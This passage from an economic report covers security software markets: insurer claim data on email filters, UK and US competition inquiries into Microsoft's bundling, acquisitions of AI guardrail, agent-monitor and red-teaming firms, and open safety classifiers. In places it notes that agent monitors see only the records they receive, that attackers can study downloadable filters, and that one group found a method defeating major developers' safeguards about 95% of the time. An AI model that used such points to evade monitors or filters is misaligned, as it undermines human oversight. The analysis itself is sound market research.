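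Testers are starting to give more attention to fraud. SE Labs' *All reports* argues that email security tests must include messages that exploit trust without a harmful link or attachment. Artifact Security (2026) designed a test of Google, Microsoft, Barracuda, Check Point and Darktrace around phishing and this kind of fraud, and also measured how well each product contains a threat after delivery. Older tests that concentrated on spam and malware are a poor guide to the losses insurers now see.

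### Good filters, badly set up

A company can buy a strong gateway and still receive unfiltered email if its mail server accepts messages that bypass the gateway. In 2024, At-Bay scanned its customers for one such misconfiguration.

| Vendor | Customers with the set-up error | Email claim rate (average = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Appriver | 5.8% | 134 |
| Mimecast | 6.4% | 63 |
| Intermedia | 7.6% | 102 |
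| Sophos | 9.3% | 164 |
| Proofpoint | 11.3% | 89 |
| Barracuda | 11.9% | 128 |

In the worst case, where attackers always exploit setup errors, these errors could matter more than a moderate difference in detection. A filter that catches 95% of attacks when set up correctly would stop 84% on average if 11.9% of customers set it up wrongly. One that catches 90% would stop 85% if 5.8% of customers set it up wrongly.

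At-Bay had not yet seen the error cause claims, and its figures support that. The error was present in 7% of claims, which is within the range for customers in general. A dangerous error should be more common among companies that made a claim. The table also doesn't show more claims for vendors whose customers often make the error. At-Bay expected attackers to start using such errors eventually. It also cites *Unfiltered* (Rao and colleagues, University of California San Diego, 2024), which examined thousands of internet domains and found that a significant number were open to harmful email because of this error.

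At-Bay's clearest evidence that companies with good products still suffer losses comes from ransomware. In 2025, 60% of the Akira group's victims had a leading endpoint detection product. The only victims that avoided having all their files encrypted also had people watching the alarms around the clock. About two-thirds of the attacks came at night or at the weekend, so an alarm that nobody saw until morning was of little use. At-Bay sells such a monitoring service, and companies that pay for one probably also take more care in other ways.

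Vendors may share the blame for poor set-up. Tyra argued that a product is not good if it does well when its maker configures it but fails when ordinary customers do. At-Bay suggested that Google's low claim rate comes partly from switching on many protections by default. These points favour simple built-in tools, especially for small companies without security staff, and give laboratories a reason to test products as customers run them.

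### How much specialists added, and whether buyers noticed

In the 2024 edition, most specialists' customers had lower claim rates than companies on Microsoft 365 alone, but every specialist's customers had higher claim rates than companies on Google Workspace alone. Compared with Microsoft 365 alone, the claim rate was 57% lower for Mimecast's customers, 38% lower for Proofpoint's, about 10% lower for Barracuda's and Appriver's, and 13% higher for Sophos's. Tyra warned against these comparisons, so the 57% is not an estimate of how much a company on Microsoft 365 would lower its claim rate by adding Mimecast.

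Some specialists also did better than the built-in filters in the SE Labs tests, while Microsoft's own data show a benefit close to zero from an add-on. The best specialists probably did improve on Microsoft's basic filter. The size of the improvement is unknown, and it would be smaller for customers who already had Defender for Office 365. The evidence does not show an advantage for the average specialist.

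At-Bay's pricing gave its customers a financial reason to act on its figures. In October 2022, a typical company with 25 employees paid $5,137 a year for insurance if it used Google or Mimecast, $6,988 with another specialist filter, $7,603 with Microsoft 365 alone and $9,783 with its own Exchange server. A company on Microsoft 365 could save $2,466 a year on insurance, or about $99 per employee, by adding Mimecast. At 200 employees, the saving was about $44 per employee.

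An insurer can sensibly offer this discount without knowing whether Mimecast prevents claims, as long as Mimecast's customers keep claiming less often. They might do so because they are careful companies. A careless company that bought Mimecast for the discount would pay less for insurance but might be no safer.

There is little sign that the rankings changed what companies bought. At-Bay does not report how many customers switched products after seeing them, and in 2024 it still described Microsoft 365 as having a much larger market share than Google Workspace. A company leaving Microsoft 365 has to move its files and calendars as well as its email, which may be too much trouble for a lower premium. Companies choosing a specialist would have gotten inconsistent guidance from the rankings, since Sophos went from near the top to the bottom and back.

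Specialists found buyers despite the free filters. Forrester (2025) described a "golden age of email security" that lasted through 2023 and 2024 after a decade of stagnation. The rise in email fraud could explain that growth even if test scores played no part.

Microsoft did respond to quality figures, at least its own. Its measurements showed that add-ons helped most with sorting promotional email, where they improved filtering by about 15% over the year. Microsoft then built a Promotions folder into Outlook, which will be on by default once it is generally available. Customers will get the feature without buying an add-on, and add-on vendors will lose part of their clearest measured advantage over the built-in filter.

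## Bundled security software before competition authorities

Product tests and insurance claims show how well security tools work, but little about why companies buy them. Competition authorities are better placed to find out because they can order a company to hand over sales figures and internal documents, and they also hear from its customers and rivals. When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its case on Microsoft's business software, it already had figures for Microsoft's British sales and users that a survey could not have supplied.

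This evidence has its own weaknesses. Most parties that make submissions want a particular result, and the CMA publishes commercially sensitive figures only as ranges. Authorities also examine whether a company has too much market power, which it can have even if its product is good.

### The UK case

On 14 May 2026 the CMA began to investigate whether Microsoft has "strategic market status" in business software. The CMA can set rules for how a company with this status behaves, whether or not it has done anything wrong. The CMA's *Notice under section 11(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* lists five kinds of product: office software, Windows for personal computers, Windows for servers, database software and security software. The security products are Defender; Entra, which controls who can log in to what; and Intune, which manages a company's laptops and other devices.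 The CMA is also examining how far AI products such as Microsoft's Copilot belong in each group.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields guardrail is not on the list, but the CMA defines the groups by what products do and includes new products. Its definition of security software covers tools that detect threats to applications and data, so a guardrail could fit.

In Microsoft's 2025 financial year, between 20 and 30 million people in UK organisations used its main security suite, which brought in $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or roughly $33 to $75 per user. Microsoft therefore charges for its security software, but its popular E3 and E5 packages include versions of Defender, Entra and Intune, and a company that has bought a package pays nothing more to use them.

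The CMA proposed to give Microsoft the status on 16 October 2026. It must make its final decision by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA found a "strong position" in each area it investigated and attributed this to the barriers customers face when they switch. These barriers include commercial practices and the advantages of integration (Woollacott, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, 2026).

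The CMA has so far raised a concern about Microsoft's bundling but has not reached a finding. It thinks customers may be put off buying an alternative when Microsoft's package already includes the feature, and it plans to investigate whether this limits choice. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) reports that security bundles are among the issues the CMA has identified.

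Defaults are a separate issue. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026), an invitation to comment, raises the possibility that default settings, or the number of steps needed to enable an alternative, steer users towards Microsoft's products. The CMA stressed that it had no view at that stage on whether this called for action.

The same document asks whether Microsoft's products share data with one another that rivals cannot get. This could matter a great deal for agent monitors, because a monitor can only check the steps recorded in the data it receives. If Microsoft's own monitor received a fuller record of what Copilot does than a specialist's monitor, it could catch more harmful runs even with a worse detection method.

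### Microsoft's position in security software

The case is weaker for security software than for Windows or Office. The shares below come from the CMA's notice, except the last, which comes from CRN's *Microsoft Says It Is 'Committed To Ensuring A Level Playing Field'*.

| Product | Microsoft's share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems for personal computers | 90–100% | 2023 |
| Office software | 80–90% | 2022 |
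| Operating systems for servers, by revenue | 70–80% | 2023 |
| Relational databases, on several measures | 20–40% | 2019–2023 |
| Endpoint security | 28.6% | 2024 |

In a 2025 inquiry into cloud services, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had significant market power in four products, none of which was security software. The CMA counts login and device management as security software, along with endpoint security.

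But a modest share doesn't rule out market power. The CMA reached that conclusion about databases partly because few customers were willing to leave Microsoft's product. The argument about security therefore depends on how hard switching is. In its notice, the CMA suggests that a company using a rival's security tools alongside Microsoft's other software may have to retrain staff, redesign its security procedures and build technical connections between the products. It also found in the cloud inquiry that Entra did not work seamlessly with other companies' login software.

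Some of the evidence for these points is thin. The CMA cites provisional European Commission findings about office software, which Microsoft disputes, to support its point about switching costs. It cites Cloudflare, which sells competing security services, for the claim that technical restrictions may push customers towards Defender. This evidence was enough to open the case because the CMA needed only reasonable grounds to think that it might be able to designate Microsoft.

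### What is known about purchasing

*Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026), the CMA's case page, describes research the CMA commissioned from Jigsaw Research to study how Microsoft's UK customers decide what to buy, what alternatives they have, and whether they could switch. The research is qualitative, so it is suited to finding customers' reasons but cannot establish what share of companies act on each one. It focuses on choice and switching rather than how well the chosen products protect anyone.

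Almost all the Microsoft 365 customers who gave evidence to the cloud inquiry had already said that the alternatives did less, that switching would be costly, and that they wanted to use the same software as other companies. The last reason makes sense for office software, since companies exchange documents. Two companies don't need the same guardrail to do business, so evidence about Office may overstate how firmly customers are tied to Microsoft's security tools. But if Grigg is right that security managers feel safest owning what everyone else owns, they may want the same software just as much without that practical reason.

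The European Commission provisionally concluded that people choosing office software concentrated on getting Microsoft's and often did not consider competing offers, which bears more directly on buyers' ignorance of quality. Security tools that arrive in the same package may get even less thought. A company that renews a three-year agreement makes one large decision about email and documents, and may never discuss which guardrail is best.

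Surveys by interested parties add little. CCIA, a trade group that wants the CMA to act on Microsoft's licensing, cites a poll of 512 UK IT decision-makers in which 67% thought that restrictive software licences often made it harder to take decisions that would raise productivity. The word "restrictive" in the question encourages agreement, and the answers concern software licences in general, not security products.

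### Microsoft's reply and its rivals' submissions

Microsoft (2026) told the CMA in June that it faces intense competition in all five activities. It named CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks and Google-owned Wiz as competitors in security, and Okta and others in login software. Microsoft said its packages suit small organisations that want one supplier, while others can combine Microsoft 365 with products such as Okta for logins and CrowdStrike for laptops. It described Copilot as an optional paid extra. Microsoft has since objected that the CMA's proposal is too broad and treats commercial success as evidence of entrenched power, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

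The success of CrowdStrike and Okta shows that customers who want a specialist's product can get one, but not how many more would have chosen a specialist if Microsoft had charged separately for its tools. Microsoft also cites Okta's finding that 48% of Okta's customers use Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. But every company in that sample has already bought login software from another vendor, so the figure leaves out the companies the CMA is worried about.

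Specialists can also increase their sales while losing market share. According to CRN, Microsoft's share of endpoint security rose from 25.8% in 2023 to 28.6% in 2024, so its rivals' combined share fell from 74.2% to 71.4%. If these are shares of revenue, the rivals' total sales still grew if the market grew by more than about 4%. Microsoft's claim that its competitors are growing and the CMA's claim that Microsoft is gaining on them can therefore both be true.

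Microsoft says in its reply that its software and that of Darktrace, a competing British security company, together block 25% more threats than either does alone. The figure comes from Darktrace's own blog. Taken literally, it means that neither product alone stops more than 80% of threats, since a 25% improvement on a higher rate would exceed 100%. It is also hard to reconcile with the 0.13% average improvement that Microsoft reported for add-ons to its email filter. The two figures may cover different products and threats, but a buyer who read both would not know whether a specialist's tool was worth paying for.

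Microsoft's rivals have mostly written about cost and the cloud. Google and the Open Cloud Coalition both supported the CMA's proposal. Google warned that restrictive licences could raise prices and reduce choice, and the Open Cloud Coalition cited a Social Market Foundation estimate that Microsoft's licensing costs the UK public sector about £60 million a year. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing (2026) called Microsoft's power in business software "unparalleled". These groups may be right about prices, but higher prices are not evidence that the software protects buyers less well.

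### Teams and the size of the discount

The European Commission's case about Microsoft Teams is the closest precedent with an outcome. The Commission worried that selling Teams with Office gave it a "distribution advantage", according to IT Pro's *Microsoft breached EU antitrust rules with Teams bundling practices*. The case ended without a fine in September 2025, when the Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to separate the products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Teams Settlement Offer Ends EU Abuse Probe* (2025). Microsoft must offer its office packages without Teams at a suitably lower price, make Teams work better with competing programs, and let customers take their data with them. Microsoft applies these terms worldwide, but the CMA cannot enforce them in Britain.

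The effect of a similar rule for security software would depend heavily on the discount. In the earlier example, a buyer had to be 87.5% sure that the specialist's guardrail was better before giving up the free one. If the provider took $2,000 off the package for customers who declined its guardrail, a buyer would still have to be 82.5% sure. With a $20,000 discount, the buyer would have to be only 37.5% sure. A rule that required Microsoft to offer a package without its security tools, but let it charge almost the same price, would therefore have little effect.

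### The American inquiry and the free upgrades

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft in November 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that one of its main subjects was the bundling of office and security software with cloud services. Briefly's *FTC digs deeper into Microsoft's bundling and licensing practices* reports that the FTC later sent demands for information to at least six of Microsoft's competitors, asking about AI, security and login software built into Windows and Office, among other things. These accounts describe what the FTC suspects and wants to know, not what it can prove.

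Fortune's sources said the FTC saw Microsoft's security failings, together with its size as a government contractor, as an example of its problematic market power. The reasoning is that a company with strong competitors would lose customers after serious failures, so a company that keeps its customers may face little competition. But customers might also stay because they think a rival would have failed too, or because they blame the attackers.

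The inquiry followed reporting by ProPublica on Microsoft's dealings with the US government. After several well-known cyberattacks, Microsoft offered federal agencies upgraded security services free for a limited time. When the free period ended, many agencies found it hard to leave, according to a summary by Android Authority. Critics said the offer sidelined other security suppliers and tied the government more closely to Microsoft's cloud.

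Such an offer can be profitable even if the products are no better than their competitors'. Suppose an agency would have to spend $300,000 to return to its former supplier, and the next contract runs for three years. Microsoft could then charge up to $100,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the agency gained anything by leaving. But agencies would also stay if the upgrades worked well. Distinguishing these explanations requires data on how many intrusions the agencies suffered before and after the upgrade and which tools they gave up. The reporting on sales and contracts is not enough to establish this.

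ProPublica reports that in the SolarWinds attack, Russian state hackers exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product and stole data from several agencies. An engineer had warned product leaders about the weakness years before, but they refused to fix it, partly because they feared losing ground to competitors. Competitive pressure seems to have made protection worse here, which complicates the case for more competition. The secure firewalls in Schneier's essay lost out for a similar reason.

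### Whether anyone has measured protection

The law does not require the CMA to measure how well Microsoft's security software protects customers. To designate Microsoft, the CMA has to show that the company is large enough, that its activities have a link to the UK, and that it has both entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. It can then impose rules on conduct without proving past or present harm. In its invitation to comment, the CMA planned to use information requests, customer research, market shares and an analysis of profits. These help to show whether customers are tied to Microsoft, but not whether Defender stops fewer attacks than the products it displaces. The laboratory record described earlier is much better evidence on that question.

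The gap matters most when an authority chooses a remedy. The CMA accepts that integration can bring security benefits, and built-in protection reaches companies that would never have bought any. Suppose a cloud provider switches on a guardrail that stops 60% of attacks for all its customers, and a new rule makes it ask each company to choose instead. A company that moves to a specialist's 80% tool gains 20 percentage points, but a company that ends up with no guardrail loses 60. Average protection rises only if more than three companies move to the specialist for every one that drops out.

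An authority with the CMA's powers could test this in a way that outside researchers cannot, by requiring Microsoft and the specialists to supply records of which customers changed products, when they did so, and what intrusions they later reported. Companies that dropped a specialist because a renewed package happened to include Defender would be especially informative, because they did not switch in response to an attack or a change in their own security. Comparing their losses before and after the switch with those of similar companies that kept the specialist would give a far better estimate of the effect of bundling than market shares can.

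## Acquisitions and built-in guardrails in the AI safety tool market

Most evidence on how the AI safety tool market is changing comes from announced deals, funding rounds and analysts' opinions, which are a good guide to who owns the tools but a poor guide to how well they work.

### Eighteen purchases in 28 months

In August 2026 the security company Fortinet bought Virtue AI for its automated testing of AI systems and its protection of agents while they run (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026). Two weeks earlier Anaconda, which sells a platform for building AI applications, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance features (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026).

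The table lists these and 16 other purchases, some of which have not yet closed. For deals up to September 2025, the prices come from Forrester and most of the dates from Security Careers Help's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush*, an unsigned blog post that gives a lower price for Robust Intelligence than Forrester does. The exception is Pangea, whose purchase CrowdStrike (2025) itself announced.

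| Date | Buyer | Company bought | What it makes | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Tests of AI models | $400–500 million |
| Apr 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Red teaming, protection for running systems | $650 million |
| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | Detection of AI-related risks | $105 million |
| Jun 2025 | Snyk | Invariant Labs | Protection for running agents | Undisclosed |
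| Aug 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitoring of generative AI use | $250 million |
| Sep 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | AI governance | $300–350 million |
| Sep 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Guardrail | $180 million |
| Sep 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Protection for AI use and development | $260 million |
| Sep 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Guardrail | $300 million |
| Early 2026 | Proofpoint | Acuvity | Agent security | Undisclosed |
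| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Red teaming and evaluation | Undisclosed |
| May 2026 | Akamai | LayerX | Controls on AI use in browsers | $205 million |
| Jun 2026 | SailPoint | Entro | Agent security | $200 million |
| Aug 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | AI security and compliance | – |
| Aug 2026 | Fortinet | Virtue AI | Testing, protection for running agents | – |
| Nov 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | Agent monitor | $400 million |
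| Nov 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Red-teaming tool | $95 million |
| Dec 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Agent monitor | $700 million |

The LayerX figure comes from Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, and the Entro figure from Deutscher (2026), in *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*. The list would be longer if it included companies that manage agents' logins and permissions, since Cisco, Okta, Check Point and others bought several of those in 2026.

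The 13 deals with a known price total about $4.1 billion, which is modest for this industry. CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to pay $43.9 billion for Zscaler alone, according to *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026).

Fifteen companies made the 18 purchases, and most of them sell broad security suites. AWS, Microsoft and Google, which sell guardrails under their own names, are not among the buyers. A specialist therefore competes both with cloud companies that already have the customer's cloud contract and with security vendors that already have the customer's firewall or endpoint contract. With so many buyers, no company has bought up the specialists, and a founder who wants to sell probably has a choice of bidders.

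Companies that develop AI models are buying security firms too. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, and *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Anthropic and Cohere among the companies that announced significant cybersecurity deals in October 2026.

According to Forrester, the acquirers in the first wave of purchases wanted staff and a quicker route to market, but above all they did not want to be the only large vendor with nothing to offer on AI. Grigg describes security managers who feel safest owning what everyone else owns, and the vendors seem to have felt much the same. Founders sold because customers' budgets were tight and because a small company struggles to meet every country's rules on where software and data must be kept. A specialist may therefore agree to be acquired even if customers prefer its product to the bundled one.

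An acquirer has a motive to shelve what it buys only if it already sells something similar. F5 says Zenity covers uses that F5's existing AI security products do not. Zenity's software maps the agents in a company's network, checks each action against the customer's rules, and, if an action breaks one, blocks it or shuts down the agent. F5 expects the cost of integrating Zenity to reduce profit margins and has cut its earnings forecast for the year by 4.1%. F5 would not need to spend money on integration if it planned to shelve the product.

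CrowdStrike's acquisitions could leave it with overlapping products. It bought Pangea in 2025 to protect companies' use of AI, and Fiddler, which it plans to acquire, also has a set of small models that filter malicious prompts and harmful replies (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). CrowdStrike has little reason to maintain two filters for the same job. If it drops one, it may keep the one that fits its platform more easily, even if the other detects more.

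### What became of the products

*The AI agent security acquisition wave*, a blog post, predicts that after a specialist vendor is bought, its engineers will spend the next year connecting the product to the acquirer's systems, which slows improvements to the product itself. It also predicts that the acquirer will change the price or fold the product into a larger package, and that the documentation will look abandoned within 18 months. The post offers no measurements, and it discloses that its author develops Pipelock, a free competitor to the purchased tools. Four products allow a partial check of these predictions.

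Outside researchers could still test Lakera Guard as an online service after Check Point agreed to buy its maker. When Waibl and colleagues did so in 2026, it caught more attacks than in the 2025 test but raised many more false alarms. Different settings could explain the change, but the results do not suggest that Check Point has let the product decline.

CalypsoAI's guardrail is now part of F5's products for delivering and protecting applications, according to kenhuangus's *Agentic AI Security*. Palit and Woods were able to score it alone, but the more recent SecureIQLab test scored F5's guardrails as an addition to the company's other security products.

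**Protect AI's** red teaming and its controls for running systems are now part of Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, according to the same newsletter. Protect AI also maintained LLM Guard, the free tool whose results hardly changed between the 2025 and 2026 tests. LLM Guard may have been neglected after the sale because it brings in no revenue, but the two test teams may also have run the same version, and plenty of free software stagnates without its maker being sold.

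Promptfoo lets developers run simulated attacks on their own AI systems before release. Investors reportedly valued the company at $86 million in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI will build the technology into Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents.

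Promptfoo still works with the models of OpenAI's competitors, according to *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* by Sacra, an investor-research site. But a company that uses several providers may doubt that a tool owned by one of them will test all of them equally hard. A buyer can't easily check this, because a red-teaming tool's report doesn't show the weaknesses the tool missed. Sacra expects such buyers to consider alternatives including Protect AI, which had already sold itself to Palo Alto Networks but would at least be neutral between model makers.

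Promptfoo's code is open source under a permissive licence, so anyone may keep running or modifying the versions already published. This protection, which the blog post emphasizes, is real but covers only existing code. Attacks change, so a 2026 version of a red-teaming tool would be a poor test of a system in 2028 unless somebody paid to keep it current.

Repricing is the hardest prediction to check because large customers usually negotiate privately and the price of a package covers much more than the guardrail. In autumn 2025, Forrester was still advising CISOs to ask their vendors whether AI security would be bundled or sold separately.

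CrowdStrike's plans for Fiddler and Dreadnode suggest what will be common. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports that Fiddler will become Falcon Observe on CrowdStrike's Falcon platform. Fiddler's technology already works with agents built with Amazon's and Google's tools, so CrowdStrike's customers could use it on more than one cloud. CrowdStrike will add Dreadnode's simulated attacks to Falcon Guardian, which protects agents and will recommend improvements based on what the attacks find. One company will then sell both the diagnosis and the remedy, which is the conflict of interest that Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe in medicine, though independent specialists often sell both as well.

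### Guardrails that come with a cloud or a model

OpenAI's moderation service is free. AWS, Microsoft and Google charge for their guardrails by the amount of text checked, but their prices are low enough to make little difference to the buyer's choice. If a provider charged 15 cents per thousand messages, protecting the chatbot with 1,000,000 prompts a month would cost $1,800 a year. In the earlier purchase example, a buyer had to be 87.5% sure that the specialist's tool was better before giving up a free one. At $1,800 a year, the buyer would still have to be 83% sure.

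Customers may have to switch on a guardrail that comes with an existing contract, choose the kinds of content it detects and set its sensitivity. In NeuralTrust's test, the sensitivity setting greatly affected what AWS's guardrail caught. A buyer who can't judge quality will also struggle to choose a setting and will probably keep the one the vendor suggests. That setting may be lenient, because customers complain about false alarms.

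Take-up is low. The consulting firm BCG surveyed about 300 cybersecurity leaders and found that fewer than 20% had adopted tools to detect prompt injection, although the biggest cloud companies sell them. Only 23% monitored or logged what their agents did. Some respondents may have overlooked filters that their model provider runs for them. Even so, far more companies would have a guardrail if convenience were enough to sell one. Bundling has also mostly not delivered its promised benefit of protecting companies that would otherwise go without.

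BCG also found that companies with more of these controls were far less likely to report serious harm from attacks on their AI systems or from data leaks to AI tools. Careful companies probably have more controls and fewer incidents, which would exaggerate the benefit. But companies without monitoring miss some of their incidents, which would hide part of the benefit.

The cloud companies do not seem to owe their success to familiarity alone. In BCG's survey, CISOs preferred the companies that develop leading AI models, closely followed by security platforms such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Cloud providers and start-ups were far behind. The question covered security products with built-in AI, which could include tools that use AI to defend ordinary computers, so the answers are only a rough guide to the guardrail market.

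### Free classifiers and the "false sense of security"

In October 2025 OpenAI released two guardrails that anyone can download for free, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Both are classifiers, which sort messages into allowed and forbidden. Companies used to have to collect examples of forbidden messages and train a classifier on them, then do it again whenever their rules changed. OpenAI's classifiers apply a written policy, so customers can change the rules by editing the policy.

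In *OpenAI's new safety tools*, Nolan (2025) reports the objection that these classifiers could give companies a false sense of security. Anyone can download them, so attackers can study the filter a company relies on. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that publishing the models helps attackers as well as defenders.

Two other researchers thought the release worthwhile. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term harm, but argued that defences become sturdier when many people can examine them. He also thought the classifiers would help small companies that could not train their own. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that determined attackers get through anyway, so a free filter is useful against the less determined. His group had accidentally found a method that defeated the major developers'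 safeguards about 95% of the time.

If Trager is right, closed guardrails can also create a false sense of security. Customers may feel safer because the filter is secret, even though they are less able to check it. Companies and neutral researchers can test a downloaded classifier as thoroughly as they like, and several downloadable guardrails did very well in the researchers' tests.

A policy-based classifier brings a new uncertainty because how much it catches depends partly on how well the customer wrote the policy. A published detection rate may therefore not hold for the customer's own version. The customer no longer needs thousands of examples to train the filter but still needs a few hundred to test it. A company that skips testing because the tool seemed easy to set up would have the false confidence that critics worry about.

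John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, raised a separate concern that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's classifiers, it also adopts OpenAI's idea of what is safe. Letting customers write their own policies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the same model still interprets every policy. A weakness in that model would affect all its users at once.

Nolan suggests that OpenAI may also have wanted to reduce the advantage of its competitor Anthropic, which had a reputation among business customers for stronger safety controls. This motive helps explain why a company would give away a product that specialists have to charge for, since OpenAI earns its money from the models that the guardrail protects, but it has no bearing on whether the classifiers work.

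### A forecast of absorption

In October 2026 Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, predicted that stand-alone detection of prompt injection would disappear as a product, saying it is "on borrowed time" (Zorz, 2026, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*). He expects model providers and vendors of gateways, the software through which a company routes its AI traffic, to include it in their own guardrails. He also expects tools that scan models for flaws to become features of cloud security platforms or of the software that developers already use.

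Care compares this market with the early market for fraud detection, which Care helped define as an analyst at Gartner. Vendors at first sold separate tools, one recognising a customer's device and another applying rules to payments. The business that lasted combined all these signals to decide, as each payment was made, whether to allow it. Care expects the equivalent for AI to be a tool that decides what an agent may do, based on who it is acting for.

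On this account, absorption could improve protection. A filter that processes only a message has little information for determining whether "send the file to this address" is an attack. A combined tool can also use data on which employee started the agent and which addresses that employee normally writes to. Buyers who prefer the combined tool would be choosing the better product, and their choice could be explained without assuming that they cannot judge quality.

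The argument is weaker if the provider adds a mediocre filter to its gateway. Test results conflict on whether dedicated detectors or general-purpose models catch more prompt injections, so it is unclear whether a model provider's own guardrail would be worse. Care's view is one analyst's judgement, and KuppingerCole, like other research firms, advises companies on such purchases. The recent deals are nevertheless consistent with Care's view.

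### New money for specialists

Investors are still funding specialists. On 3 September 2026, AIR Security announced $50 million in funding for a firewall that looks for malicious instructions and excessive permissions in the add-ons and outside tools an agent uses (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). On the same day, HiddenLayer, an older specialist, announced $100 million (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). That is twice what it raised in 2023. Straiker, which both tests and monitors agents, had raised $64 million in June (Alspach, 2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*).

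Cybersecurity funding rose by about 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while the number of deals fell at every stage. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) reports that seed deals, the first outside money most start-ups receive, fell for the second quarter in a row. More than a third of the American seed deals still went to AI security companies, most of which are working on securing agents. The investment firm DataTribe, which counted the deals, thinks the decline may be ordinary variation.

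Start-ups now need more revenue to raise a Series A, the round after seed. A few years ago, a common rule of thumb was about $1 million a year. DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong Series A closer to $3 million. This makes it harder for a company with an excellent detector but few customers to raise the money it needs to survive until buyers discover that its product is better, which could take years.

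F5 is paying about $200 million more for Zenity than investors last valued it at, a premium of 40%. Sales like this may lead investors to fund a specialist that they expect to sell within three years, as in Rasmusen's account of entry for buyout. Plentiful funding therefore shows that people expect to make money from new guardrails and monitors, but not that they expect the makers to survive as independent companies.

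Some specialists are trying to build their own distribution advantage. Alspach reports that Noma Security hired an experienced executive to recruit resellers, and that Operant AI is arranging for infrastructure companies to embed its protection in the systems that run AI models. Resellers could in principle compare products for customers who cannot, since one careful test would serve hundreds of buyers. Justin Tibbs of Presidio, a large American reseller, told Alspach that the company was trying to work out which young companies had lasting value and which offered only a narrow feature. Presidio is therefore judging the business as much as the product, and might reject a narrow product with an excellent detection rate.

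### Consolidation or crowding out

The market has consolidated, but this is crowding out only if the surviving product protects customers less well than the one it displaced, and if it won because of a contract or a default setting. Neither condition has been established for any product in the table.

An acquisition is weak evidence of a guardrail's quality. F5 announced its purchase of CalypsoAI and Check Point its purchase of Lakera within five days of each other, although Palit and Woods had found that Lakera's guardrail was better than Microsoft's and CalypsoAI's was mostly worse than Microsoft's.

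The clearest sign of lost sales would be companies replacing a specialist's guardrail with a weaker built-in one at contract renewal. BCG found that most of its CISOs had already reduced the number of vendors in 18 of 24 product categories, and SecurityWeek describes a similar preference in 2025 for fewer vendors and larger contracts. But these findings cover security products in general. Fewer than one company in five has prompt-injection detection, so most potential customers have no specialist to drop. Any crowding out at this stage would mainly affect future sales, which are much harder to observe than cancelled contracts.

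BCG thinks that the best stand-alone product in a category can still win and that the companies in the middle are in most danger. That would be tolerable if buyers could tell which product was best. If they can't, the specialist that survives may be the one with the largest marketing budget rather than one with a better detector.

The earliest hint of a problem is in investment, and it is limited to stand-alone prompt filters. New money is going mostly to tools that protect agents instead, much as Care's forecast would suggest. Investors may have concluded that nobody can sell a prompt filter, however much better, against one that comes with the model. Or they may be following customers, whose worries have moved from what a chatbot says to what an agent does. Continued testing of dedicated prompt-injection detectors against the built-in ones would help distinguish these explanations. If the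 dedicated detectors keep catching many more attacks at the same false-alarm rate while their makers run out of money, that would be crowding out. If the gap closes, the dedicated detectors lost because the built-in ones had become good enough.

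## Certificates, warranties, insurance and liability as signals of quality

A company that cannot test a guardrail can still rely on someone who has tested it, or on someone who will pay if it fails. Akerlof listed guarantees and licences among the remedies for hidden quality, and security buyers have used versions of both for decades. Their success has depended heavily on who chose and paid the examiner.

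### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold companies a seal to display on their websites as a sign of good privacy practice. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular websites with and without the seal. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems measured junk mail by giving each website a fresh email address, and checked for spyware by installing the programs that websites offered.

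Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

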